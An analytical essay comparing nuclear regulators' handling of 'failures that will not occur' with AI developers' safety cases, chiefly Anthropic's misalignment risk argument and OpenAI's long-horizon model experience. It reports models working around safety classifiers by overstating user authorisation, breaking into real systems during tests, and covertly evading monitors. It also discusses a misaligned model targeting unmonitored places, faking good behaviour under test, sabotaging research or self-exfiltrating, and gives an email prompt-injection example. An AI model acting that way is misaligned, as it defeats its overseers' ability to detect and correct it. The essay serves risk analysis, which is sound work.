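# Relying on a failure not occurring as a justification for deploying AI systems

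## What does it mean to rely on a failure not occurring?

Engineers who build hazardous systems usually assume that some parts will fail, and they add equipment to deal with those failures. For a few parts no such equipment exists, so engineers have to justify running the system by arguing that those parts will not fail. Some arguments for deploying advanced AI systems now have the same form.

A nuclear power plant can be designed to handle some failures, but it relies on others not occurring. If a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor bursts, instruments detect the loss of pressure, the reactor shuts down, and emergency pumps force water into the core before the fuel overheats. If the steel vessel that holds the core bursts, the pumps may work perfectly and still fail to cool the core, because the vessel can no longer hold the water. An engineer can therefore argue that the plant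 will cope with a burst pipe, but can defend the vessel only by arguing that it will not burst.

The kind of argument does not depend only on which part is involved. An operator could also claim that a main cooling pipe will never break in two. *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), accepts that this claim might belong in the same class as the claim about the vessel.

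### Safety cases and lines of protection

The operator has to put whichever claim it makes in writing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the format emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether fixed design rules made companies examine their own hazards thoroughly. The paper lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to run it. The format has critics, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical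 evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

In British nuclear regulation, a safety case is a condition of the site licence. ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors, treats the operator as the safety case's main user. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator wants the guide, which replaced two older ones, to bring back safety cases that operators use to run a plant rather than produce mainly to satisfy the regulator. This matters for claims that something will not fail. The claim that a vessel will not burst, for example, usually assumes that staff keep the pressure within limits and look for cracks on schedule. If they stop, the claim is no longer justified, even if it remains in the safety case.

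The emergency pumps are a line of protection: a means of preventing or limiting harm after a failure has occurred. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, arranged so that no single layer's failure leads to the harm. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft that ONR (2026) plans to finalise by the end of the year, divides it into five levels:

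1. conservative design, construction and operation, so that faults do not arise;
2. alarms and controls that catch abnormal operation early;
3. safety measures that handle the faults the designers planned for;
4. procedures and equipment for severe accidents that go beyond those plans;
5. emergency response on and off the site.

The levels should be independent where possible, so that each can make up for the failure of the one before it. Level 3 can respond to a burst pipe but can do nothing useful about a burst vessel, so protection against a burst vessel depends almost entirely on level 1. Evacuation might still spare some people, so "nothing would stop it" is nearly always a slight exaggeration, though limiting the consequences of a disaster falls far short of preventing it.

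Independence is the condition that most often fails. A common cause is one event or flaw that defeats several defences, or several arguments, at once. Examples are a flood that disables both emergency pumps and a design error shared by both. Where a safety case rests on more than one argument, ONR tells inspectors to consider each separately and then look for anything that could undermine more than one of them. If two reasons for thinking a weld is sound both depend on the same badly calibrated instrument, they provide much less support than two independent reasons would.

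Discounting a failure means treating it in the safety case as one that will not happen, so the operator need not defend against its consequences. In the cases ONR describes, the operator claims that gross failure of a structure is so unlikely that it may be discounted, even though the consequences would be unacceptable. An operator has no need to discount a failure whose consequences are acceptable, and ONR wants the argument used only where the consequences are unacceptable or where nobody can show that they are acceptable. It also warns against using the argument to avoid working out what the failure would do.

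An operator who relies on a failure not occurring still tries to prevent it. An operator who discounts a burst vessel typically spends more on preventing it than on preventing almost anything else in the plant, but has no fallback if prevention fails.

### What discounting is not

Several other positions look like discounting from the outside, because in each of them a failure has no defence of its own.

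Relying on a failure not occurring is different from accepting a known residual risk. An operator who accepts a residual risk has estimated how often the failure will happen and what it will do, and has judged the risk small enough to bear. Under the British framework, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and a risk in between is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator who accepts a risk still expects that the harm may come and can prepare for it, whereas one who relies on the failure not occurring has removed it from the list of events that the plant must withstand.

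Discounting a failure is closer to accepting a residual risk than this suggests. Nobody thinks the chance of a burst vessel is exactly zero, so an operator who discounts it is in effect accepting whatever chance remains. The practical test is whether the argument that the plant is safe still holds when the failure is included. It holds for a residual risk that the operator has properly counted, because the argument already included that failure, but not for a discounted failure.

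Showing that a failure could do no serious harm is another kind of claim, because it concerns the consequences of failure rather than its likelihood. A tank of rainwater needs no backup, however often it leaks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls the AI version an inability argument, which claims that the system is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out how the system or its users could cause a disaster if nothing restrained them. The team then designs easier proxy tasks that any system capable of causing the disaster could do. If the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at them, the developer concludes that it lacks the capability to cause the disaster. This argument doesn't assume that the model means well, but the red team may miss a strategy that a user later finds, and new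 tools may make the system more capable after release.

ONR's draft principles distinguish three grounds on which an operator may leave a fault out of design basis analysis, the exercise that checks whether a plant's safety measures can handle a list of faults. The fault may be too rare, with a best-estimate frequency below about 1 in 100,000 a year. Its consequences may be low even with no protection. Or the operator may have made a specific argument that the part will not fail. This last ground corresponds to discounting. Whichever ground applies, the operator still has to show by other means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

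Overlooking a failure altogether leaves a plant with no line of protection against it, just as discounting it does, and is worse in one respect because nobody is trying to prevent the failure. Somebody has to identify a failure before anyone can discount it, which is one reason engineers in safety-critical industries commonly list the hazards before they argue about any of them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses this practice as a comparison for AI safety cases. A discounted failure can also become an overlooked one. If the reasons for discounting it are in a file that nobody reads, later staff may change the plant in a way that invalidates those reasons.

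### A defence left out and a defence nobody has

"There is no line of protection" can mean two things. Sometimes a defence exists and the operator has not fitted it. The main question is then how much of a burden fitting it would be. British law requires operators to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The usual test weighs the money, time or trouble a defence would take against the risk it would remove, and the operator may leave it out only if the burden is grossly disproportionate. ONR does not consider whether a particular company can afford the defence. An outsider can check such a claim, at least roughly, by asking how large the burden is and how much good the defence would do. The operator can also fit the defence later.

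In other cases nobody knows how to build the defence. The operator can then rely on the failure not occurring, decline to run the system, or change the design to reduce or remove the hazard. ONR's draft calls this last option inherent safety and gives the example of keeping less of the dangerous material on site. An operator can easily claim that no defence exists when the available defences cost more than it wants to pay, or when nobody has looked very hard. Reviewers should therefore ask to see how the operator searched for a defence, as well as what it found.

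### The arithmetic of two defences

Suppose that some part of a plant fails with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. Two defences stand behind it, each of which fails to work 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it, and the two are independent. Harm requires all three failures together:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

So the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million a year, although nothing in the plant is nearly that reliable. Without the two defences, the chance of harm equals the chance that the part fails. To get back to 1 in 10 million, the part would have to fail 10,000 times less often.

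Without a line of protection, the part has to be 10,000 times more reliable, which is harder to demonstrate as well as harder to engineer. Across 1,000 identical plants, a part that fails once in 1,000 years fails about once a year somewhere, so operators will soon find out if the estimate is badly off. They will usually find out without serious harm, because the defences catch nearly all the failures. A part that fails once in 10 million years fails about once in 10,000 years across the same plants, so the first sign that the estimate is badly off may be a disaster.

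The sum above depends on the two defences being independent. Add a common cause that disables both of them 1 time in 200. Write $f$ for the yearly chance of the initial failure, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the chances that each defence fails on its own, and $c$ for the chance of the common cause. The yearly chance of harm is then

$$f \times \left[\,c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2\,\right] = 0.001 \times \left[\,0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001\,\right] \approx 0.0000051,$$

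or about 5 in a million. That is some 50 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Arrangement | Chance that the part fails, per year | Chance of harm, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent defences | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two defences with a common cause | 1 in 1,000 | about 5 in a million |
| No defence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| No defence, far more reliable part | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

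A third or fourth defence barely helps if the same common cause disables it, because the risk cannot fall below $f \times c$, which is 5 in a million here. The common cause dominates the result unless its probability is below about 1 in 10,000, the chance that both defences fail independently. Few people who claim to have two independent defences have checked their independence to that standard. Even with this shared weakness, the two defences make the plant about 200 times safer than it would be with none.

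These magnitudes are close to those regulators use. ONR's draft sets two levels for the yearly risk, across a whole site, of accidents that kill 100 people or more. Above 1 in 100,000, the risk is unacceptable, and below 1 in 10 million, inspectors should not press for further improvement. If the harm in the example were on that scale, the plant with independent defences would be exactly at the lower level. The common cause would raise its risk halfway to the upper level, even though the example counts only one type of accident and ONR's levels cover the whole site. In their sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues also use 1 in 10 million a year as an illustrative limit, for an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

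Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar calculation for AI safety methods. Ten independent methods that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the ten always fail in the same circumstances, the figure stays at 1 in 10, which is worse than a single method that fails 1 time in 100. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives no value for $c$, but it is a reason not to assume that $c$ is small.

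### How the question arises for AI

A developer may have no dependable way to stop a highly capable model if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or acts in ways the developer did not intend. A developer who wants to deploy the model anyway may rely on this failure not occurring, by arguing that the model is not misaligned.

Researchers call this an alignment argument and distinguish it from inability arguments and from control arguments, which claim that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. An alignment argument does not rely on such safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) defines its aim as a low probability that a model will scheme (covertly pursue harmful goals), given that it is able to. That probability has to stay low for the whole deployment, which assumes that nobody retrains the model in a way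 that undoes its alignment and that nobody steals or tampers with it. Balesni and colleagues thought at the time that a safety case could not rest mainly on such an argument, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong one or on whether anyone could. They were willing to use it as additional support for a case built on inability or control.

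## Which AI developers argue this way, and about which failures?

Anthropic argues that its Claude models are safe to use partly because they do not have severe misalignment that runs through most of their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, it relies partly on monitoring. OpenAI described a similar mix of prevention and monitoring in July 2026. Prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, sometimes succeed, so no developer can plausibly argue that they never will.

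### The argument that discounts a failure

In March 2024, *Safety Cases* described the inability argument as one of four ways to justify deploying a model, along with control, trustworthiness and deference.

A red team supports a control argument by assuming the worst about the model's intentions, looking for the best strategies open to it, and trying to show that the safeguards defeat them. A trustworthiness argument, essentially the alignment argument under another name, is that the model could cause a disaster but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developer intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgement that another system is safe, and argues that this judgement is at least as reliable as a human expert's.

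Only the trustworthiness argument relies directly on a failure not occurring. A deference argument relies on this indirectly, because the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

A developer makes a trustworthiness argument in two steps. It tests the model in many circumstances and finds that the model always behaves as intended, for example by following the developer's rules. It then argues that the model will continue to do so in use. The second step can fail if users try harder than the testers did to get round the rules, or if a rare input never came up in testing. If one input in 10 million triggers dangerous behaviour, a million random tests have only about a 10% chance of including such an input, while a billion uses would include about 100.

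*Safety Cases* predicted that as models grew more powerful, developers would rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness, and finally deference. It also said that its two main templates for a trustworthiness argument would probably require fundamental research advances. Anthropic's current argument doesn't fit that sequence neatly, because it combines inability, control and trustworthiness.

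### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes its longest argument to misalignment in high-stakes settings. The main models it covers are Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. The worry is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them in ways that make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it. It could plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unauthorised inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

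Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's definitions, which the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out and criticises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that describes how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes and careless work do not count. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad enough range of inputs that Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing, and context-dependent if it appears in circumstances narrow enough for the tests to miss. It is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

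Anthropic then splits the risk from these pathways into three parts, each the product of three factors:

$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}, \qquad R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U$ is the fraction of that harm that nobody manages to prevent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, matches Anthropic's numbered claims to these factors:

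| Type of misalignment | Probability ($P$) | Harm if it occurs ($H$) | Fraction not prevented ($U$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

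Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the others. Claim 7 covers pathways Anthropic may have missed, and Claim 8 misalignment that somebody creates on purpose.

### Where Anthropic keeps a defence

Anthropic cannot argue that known misalignment won't occur, because it already does. It argues instead, in Claim 2, that the expected harm is low. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

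For context-dependent misalignment, Claim 4 combines several arguments. Most parallel the arguments against pervasive misalignment but are weaker, because rare behaviour is easier to miss. Another is closer to an inability argument. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. Their limited capability would still give some protection if Anthropic were wrong about a model's aims, but less as models improve.

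Claim 5 adds a line of protection. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument has four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then be able to act. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one in $n$ attempts is

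$$1 - (1-d)^n.$$

With $d$ at only 10%, 30 attempts would give about a 96% chance of detection. An advantage of monitoring is that individually poor checks can still be useful together. But the calculation assumes that the model's attempts are spread more or less at random across monitored and unmonitored places. A model that worked out which places were unmonitored could make 30 attempts there without raising its chance of detection.

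Anthropic's monitoring has gaps of that kind. In the system Mowshowitz summarises, AI monitors read much of the traffic from internal users, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. One monitor reads only a quarter of certain potentially consequential actions. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of what the system does not cover. In its filing for a stock-market flotation in October 2026, Anthropic also warned that monitoring does not reach every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, but this warning matches gaps Anthropic had already described.

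The argument is also weaker for irreversible harm, because catching one attempt in several is enough only if the damage from the successful attempts can be undone. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect a model copying itself to outside computers and limit the damage. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that Anthropic could limit the damage after an escape and is unconvinced that it can reliably prevent future ones. Anthropic is also less confident about customers' use of its models. It considers catastrophic harm there less likely than from internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

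For known and context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic does not rely entirely on the failure not occurring. It also has a partial defence of uncertain strength, and some reason to think that current models would fail if they tried to cause a catastrophe.

### Where Anthropic relies on the failure not occurring

Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lesser claims:

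- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment, a set of tests and observations of the models' behaviour, make it unlikely.

None of the four arguments is strong enough alone to support the conclusion, so Anthropic relies on their combined support. A common cause could weaken several of them at once, and the obvious one is a model's ability to hide its misalignment. According to the LessWrong post, the first argument assumes Claim 1: Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, and counts this as evidence because it believes it would have seen some. Hidden misalignment could also go undetected in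 the alignment assessment. The argument about the training process is probably less affected, since it concerns how misalignment could arise.

The importance of Claim 1 is easy to see with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis. For someone who looks for signs of misalignment and finds none,

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{no signs})}{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{no signs})} = \frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{aligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{no signs} \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\text{no signs} \mid \text{aligned})}.$$

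Suppose that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 10% before anyone looks, and that an aligned model never shows signs of misalignment. If a misaligned model had only a 5% chance of showing no signs, finding none would lower the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 180. If it had a 90% chance of showing none, the chance of misalignment would only fall to about 1 in 11. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Anthropic can draw so much reassurance from finding no signs, and why it would lose most of that reassurance if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail in that case.

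Anthropic has to re-establish Claim 1 for each new model. One of its tests, LinuxArena, measures how often a model can complete a covert task without a monitor catching it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against the older monitor in use when it launched. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight of its time. That conclusion depends partly on the fact that Anthropic switched to a stronger monitor. The claim that a model lacks covert capabilities is therefore relative to a particular set of monitors, and it can become false if models improve faster than monitors do.

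If Claim 3 is wrong, only Claim 6 remains, and it is much weaker: catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If, for illustration, "somewhat likely" means two times in three, mitigation reduces the expected harm to a third, whereas the two independent defences in the earlier power-plant example reduced it by a factor of 10,000. Claim 3 would then have to provide nearly all of the safety. If every unmitigated case led to catastrophe, and Anthropic wanted the chance of catastrophe from this source to be below 1 in 10,000, the chance of pervasive misalignment would have to be below about 3 in 10,000.

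Even a factor of three may be generous. Mowshowitz disagrees with Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment, if it exists, has already gone undetected, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. This seems mostly right. The fraction $U$ has to describe how well Anthropic's defences would work if pervasive misalignment were present and every test had missed it. In that case, the model is probably better at concealment than Anthropic thinks, and the monitoring is probably worse. An outside investigation or an unusually clumsy action could still reveal the misalignment later, so Claim 6 has some value. But Claims 3 and 6 are likely to fail together, which limits the value of the defences because they would tend to be missing when the failure occurs.

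According to the LessWrong post, too, Anthropic's reassurance about pervasive misalignment rests less on its ability to mitigate the harm than on the harm being unlikely to arise. Anthropic formally includes the failure in its overall risk assessment, as an operator accepting a residual risk would, but in practice it comes close to discounting the failure. It gives no rating for how much harm pervasive misalignment would do, and its conclusion about overall risk would be hard to defend if such misalignment were present.

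Claim 3 is also easier to support than it may seem, because pervasive misalignment is by definition the kind that Anthropic would expect to see in training or testing. Mowshowitz points out that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or a test. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and badly the rest of the time, could be misaligned in most of its real work, and its misalignment would still count as context-dependent rather than pervasive. Anthropic would then be relying on Claims 4 and 5, which it holds with less confidence or supports with incomplete monitoring. A reader who takes "pervasive" to mean "in most real uses" could think Claim 3 rules out more than it does.

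### Claims about what the analysis leaves out

The formula covers only the eight pathways and only misalignment that arises by itself. To show that it has not overlooked a failure, Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that its threat modelling is sufficient. In Claim 8, it argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the support for Claim 7 unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and listed the ones it found.

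On engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be difficult to insert undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might insert a flaw for a modest purpose and get a much worse result than they intended. He also points out that if this one source of risk is rated "low", the total risk cannot be "very low".

Finally, Anthropic assesses the pathways one at a time, and the type of defence varies. For backdoors in code, it relies partly on a plan to build a defence later, saying that mitigation "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks what would trigger the plan and what it would involve. This seems a reasonable request, because a future defence does not reduce the risk from a model already in use.

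### The overall rating

Anthropic rated misalignment risk at about the same level for most of a year, then raised its rating. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February again rated this threat, under the heading of sabotage, as "very low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, then its most capable general-access model, as very low. The August report raised the rating to "low".

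After the first of the last two documents was published and before the second, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents, three made public on 30 July and one discovered afterwards. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

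Anthropic chose the higher rating, "low", because the incidents had made it more uncertain, even though its claims were much the same and it believed they probably still supported "very low". This is a sensible response to a surprise, but it means that the rating does not follow from the claims alone. An outsider who accepted every claim would still not know how much to raise the rating to allow for the possibility that the whole argument has missed something. Mowshowitz thinks "medium" may be nearer the truth, and adds that these ratings have no strict definitions.

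Anthropic kept the rating at "low" when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. It left Claims 5 to 8 unchanged but said that the alignment assessment gave slightly weaker support than before, because staff had spent less time using the new model. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

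### OpenAI's response to failures its tests missed

OpenAI has described a case in which it could not rely on a failure not occurring, because it already had. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, concerns a model trained to work on open-ended tasks for long periods. Persistence helps with such tasks but also gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, OpenAI noticed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and it suspended access.

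OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and worked on keeping the model aligned over long tasks, both to prevent further failures. It also gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole tasks, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks harmless. These additions could limit the harm when prevention fails.

This is much closer to defence in depth than to discounting. It worked because the first deployment was small and OpenAI could withdraw the model after seeing it misbehave. Both conditions might be absent with a more capable model that hid its behaviour until it could do something irreversible. Monitoring would then face the same difficulty as in Anthropic's Claim 6, and the developer would again depend heavily on the model being aligned. OpenAI's experience is therefore good evidence that partial defences help with visible misbehaviour,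 but weak evidence about hidden misalignment.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can succeed even if the model is not misaligned. For example, an assistant that manages someone's email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward recent invoices to a stranger. The assistant receives both the user's request and the stranger's instructions as text and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow, so it may leak the invoices while trying to be helpful.

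Developers can train models to better resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attack arrives through material the model reads rather than from the user. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for these attacks, and it also tests robustness separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. The benchmark result compares Mythos 5.1 with earlier models, and a more robust model can still obey some injected instructions.

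A low failure rate is less reassuring for injection than for a machine part, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, so later ones may do better. A developer arguing that injection will not happen would therefore need to show that attacks succeed at a rate very close to zero, even when people are actively looking for exceptions.

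The people who deploy a model, however, can often limit the damage from a successful attack without first solving the underlying problem. They can keep private files away from an assistant that reads untrusted web pages, stop it from sending messages to unfamiliar addresses, or require a person to approve payments. These measures work whether or not the model detects the attack, as long as they are enforced outside the model and the person approving payments actually checks them.

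Whether a deployment relies on prompt injection not occurring depends on what the model can access and do. If an assistant only summarises public web pages for somebody who will check the result, a successful attack may produce nothing worse than a bad summary. If the same assistant can read confidential files and send them anywhere without approval, only its robustness to injection protects the files. A business that sets it up this way is relying on a failure not occurring, even though it had other options.

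## When do nuclear regulators accept a failure that nothing would stop?

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sometimes accepts a safety case that discounts the gross failure of a component, such as a vessel bursting or a pipe breaking in two. It calls the components in these cases "highest reliability" components. ONR neither seeks nor encourages such cases, but it assesses them on their merits when operators submit them. Many of its conditions for accepting them go back to the 1980s debate over Sizewell B, Britain's first civil pressurised water reactor.

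An operator may discount a failure only if it cannot show that the consequences would be acceptable, so it has to assess the consequences first. ONR contrasts the reactor vessel with certain chemical plant, where ordinary industrial standards may be enough because a second container around the first lets staff detect a leak and recover from it. The failure of a minor part may wreck an important one, since a broken pipe can whip about and a burst vessel can throw fragments. An operator who discounts the failure of a vessel therefore also has to show that the vessel would withstand the failure of lesser parts nearby.

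### How unlikely the failure has to be

The operator, rather than ONR, proposes a failure rate for these parts, but ONR limits how low a rate it will accept as plausible. For gross failure of a pressure vessel, it does not accept rates much below 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million a year. For a weld in pipework, the limit is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. ONR adds that no safety case can formally prove such rates, and it is hard to say whether anyone can know them at all.

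The weld limit applies to each weld, so a system with many welds is less reliable than any one of them. If 50 welds each fail once in 100 million years, one of them will fail about once in 2 million years. This helps explain why ONR wants designers to reduce the number and length of welds. Designers can't remove every weld, because a very large single forging is hard to make with good properties throughout.

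To judge how rare a failure needs to be, inspectors can start from Target 9, ONR's pair of levels for accidents that kill 100 people or more. ONR warns that a burst vessel could release up to about 100 times as much radioactive material as the target implies. Its targets trade consequences against frequency in direct proportion, so an accident 100 times worse has to be 100 times rarer:

| | Accident at the scale of Target 9 | Accident 100 times worse |
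|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in a billion a year |

Even the most reliable vessel that ONR would find plausible leaves the operator little room to meet the levels in this table. A failure rate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million a year meets the upper level for the worst accident but misses the lower one by a factor of at least 10, so no operator can show by numbers alone that such an accident is broadly acceptable. ONR also asks inspectors to consider whether one type of accident should account for only part of the site's total. If that share were a tenth, the upper level would fall to 1 in 100 million a year, the lowest failure rate ONR would believe. These figures are pessimistic, because not every burst vessel would cause the largest release.

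### Few defects, and tolerance of those that remain

A highest reliability part must be as free of defects as possible, and it must also tolerate defects, because nobody can be sure that a thick steel vessel has none. The operator therefore has to show that any defects it has missed would not matter. ONR uses "defect" broadly, for thinned walls and wrong dimensions as well as cracks.

For cracks, the operator compares the size that would break the part with the size that inspectors can reliably find. Leaving out some refinements, the defect size margin is

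$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{largest crack the part can tolerate at the end of its life}}{\text{largest crack inspectors could miss} + \text{growth in service}}.$$

ONR accepts a target margin of at least 2. Suppose a vessel could tolerate a crack 30 mm deep, inspectors reliably find anything deeper than 10 mm, and a crack might grow by 3 mm over the vessel's life. The margin is 30/(10 + 3), or about 2.3. If radiation made the steel more brittle than expected, so that it could tolerate only 24 mm, the margin would fall to about 1.8 and miss the target, even though the vessel would look the same.

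The calculation is only as reliable as the claim about which defects inspectors can find. For these parts, ONR expects the operator to qualify the whole inspection system, including the procedure, the equipment and the people. An assessment body, preferably independent, reviews the physical reasoning behind the technique and runs practical trials. General professional certification is not enough for inspectors, who usually have to find defects in blind trials, without knowing where the defects are.

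In a proof test, an operator pressurises a vessel beyond its normal load to see whether it holds. ONR does not place high confidence in arguments that infer from such a test that the vessel will not fracture later. The test may not load a crack in the worst way that service could, and the steel can deteriorate afterwards.

Sizewell A, an older gas-cooled station next to Sizewell B, shows why both requirements are needed. Its boilers had steel shells 57 mm thick, made between 1961 and 1963. In 1996 inspectors examined the welds that ran lengthwise, where they thought cracks more likely, and found only minor defects. Further investigation found extensive cracking in the welds that ran around the shells of three of one reactor's four boilers. The cracks were up to 25 mm deep, nearly half the thickness of the wall, and up to 4.4 m long. According to ONR, they had formed during heat treatment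 in the factory, so the reactor had run with them for about 30 years. The manufacturing controls had failed to prevent the cracks, and the boilers had survived because they could tolerate them. Their survival offers little reassurance, because nobody had known how much of that tolerance the cracks were using up.

### Sixteen kinds of evidence

ONR lists sixteen kinds of evidence for a case of this sort. They fall fairly naturally into four groups:

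| Group | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Design | Sound concepts and proven features; a full specification of the loads, including those from accidents; study of how the part could deteriorate; analysis of how it could fail |
| Materials and manufacture | Proven materials; tests confirming the strength and toughness of the metal and welds; high standards of manufacture; quality management at every stage |
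| Inspection and operation | Examination before and during service; defined operating limits, with devices such as overpressure protection; monitoring of operating conditions; monitoring of the material |
| Keeping the case valid | Checks that operation stays within the case's assumptions; a process for handling deviations; review of experience and research from elsewhere; control of repairs and modifications |

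About half of the list concerns what happens after the part enters service. The operator of a reactor vessel, for example, keeps samples of the same steel under similar conditions and tests them over the years, because radiation gradually makes steel brittle. Whenever the vessel is under significant stress, ONR wants it to be hot enough that the steel would stretch and tear rather than snap. The minimum temperature for this rises as the steel ages, so limits that were safe when the plant opened may later be too loose.

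ONR expects at least compliance with a recognised design code, which it treats as a well-understood starting point, and further measures in proportion to how bad the failure would be. Inspectors do not require perfection in all sixteen areas, but they check that reliability is very high throughout and that a shortcoming in one area could not by itself cause gross failure. For instance, a slightly imperfect weld might be acceptable if the steel is tough enough that inspectors would find a crack long before it became dangerous.

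### Sizewell B and "incredibility of failure"

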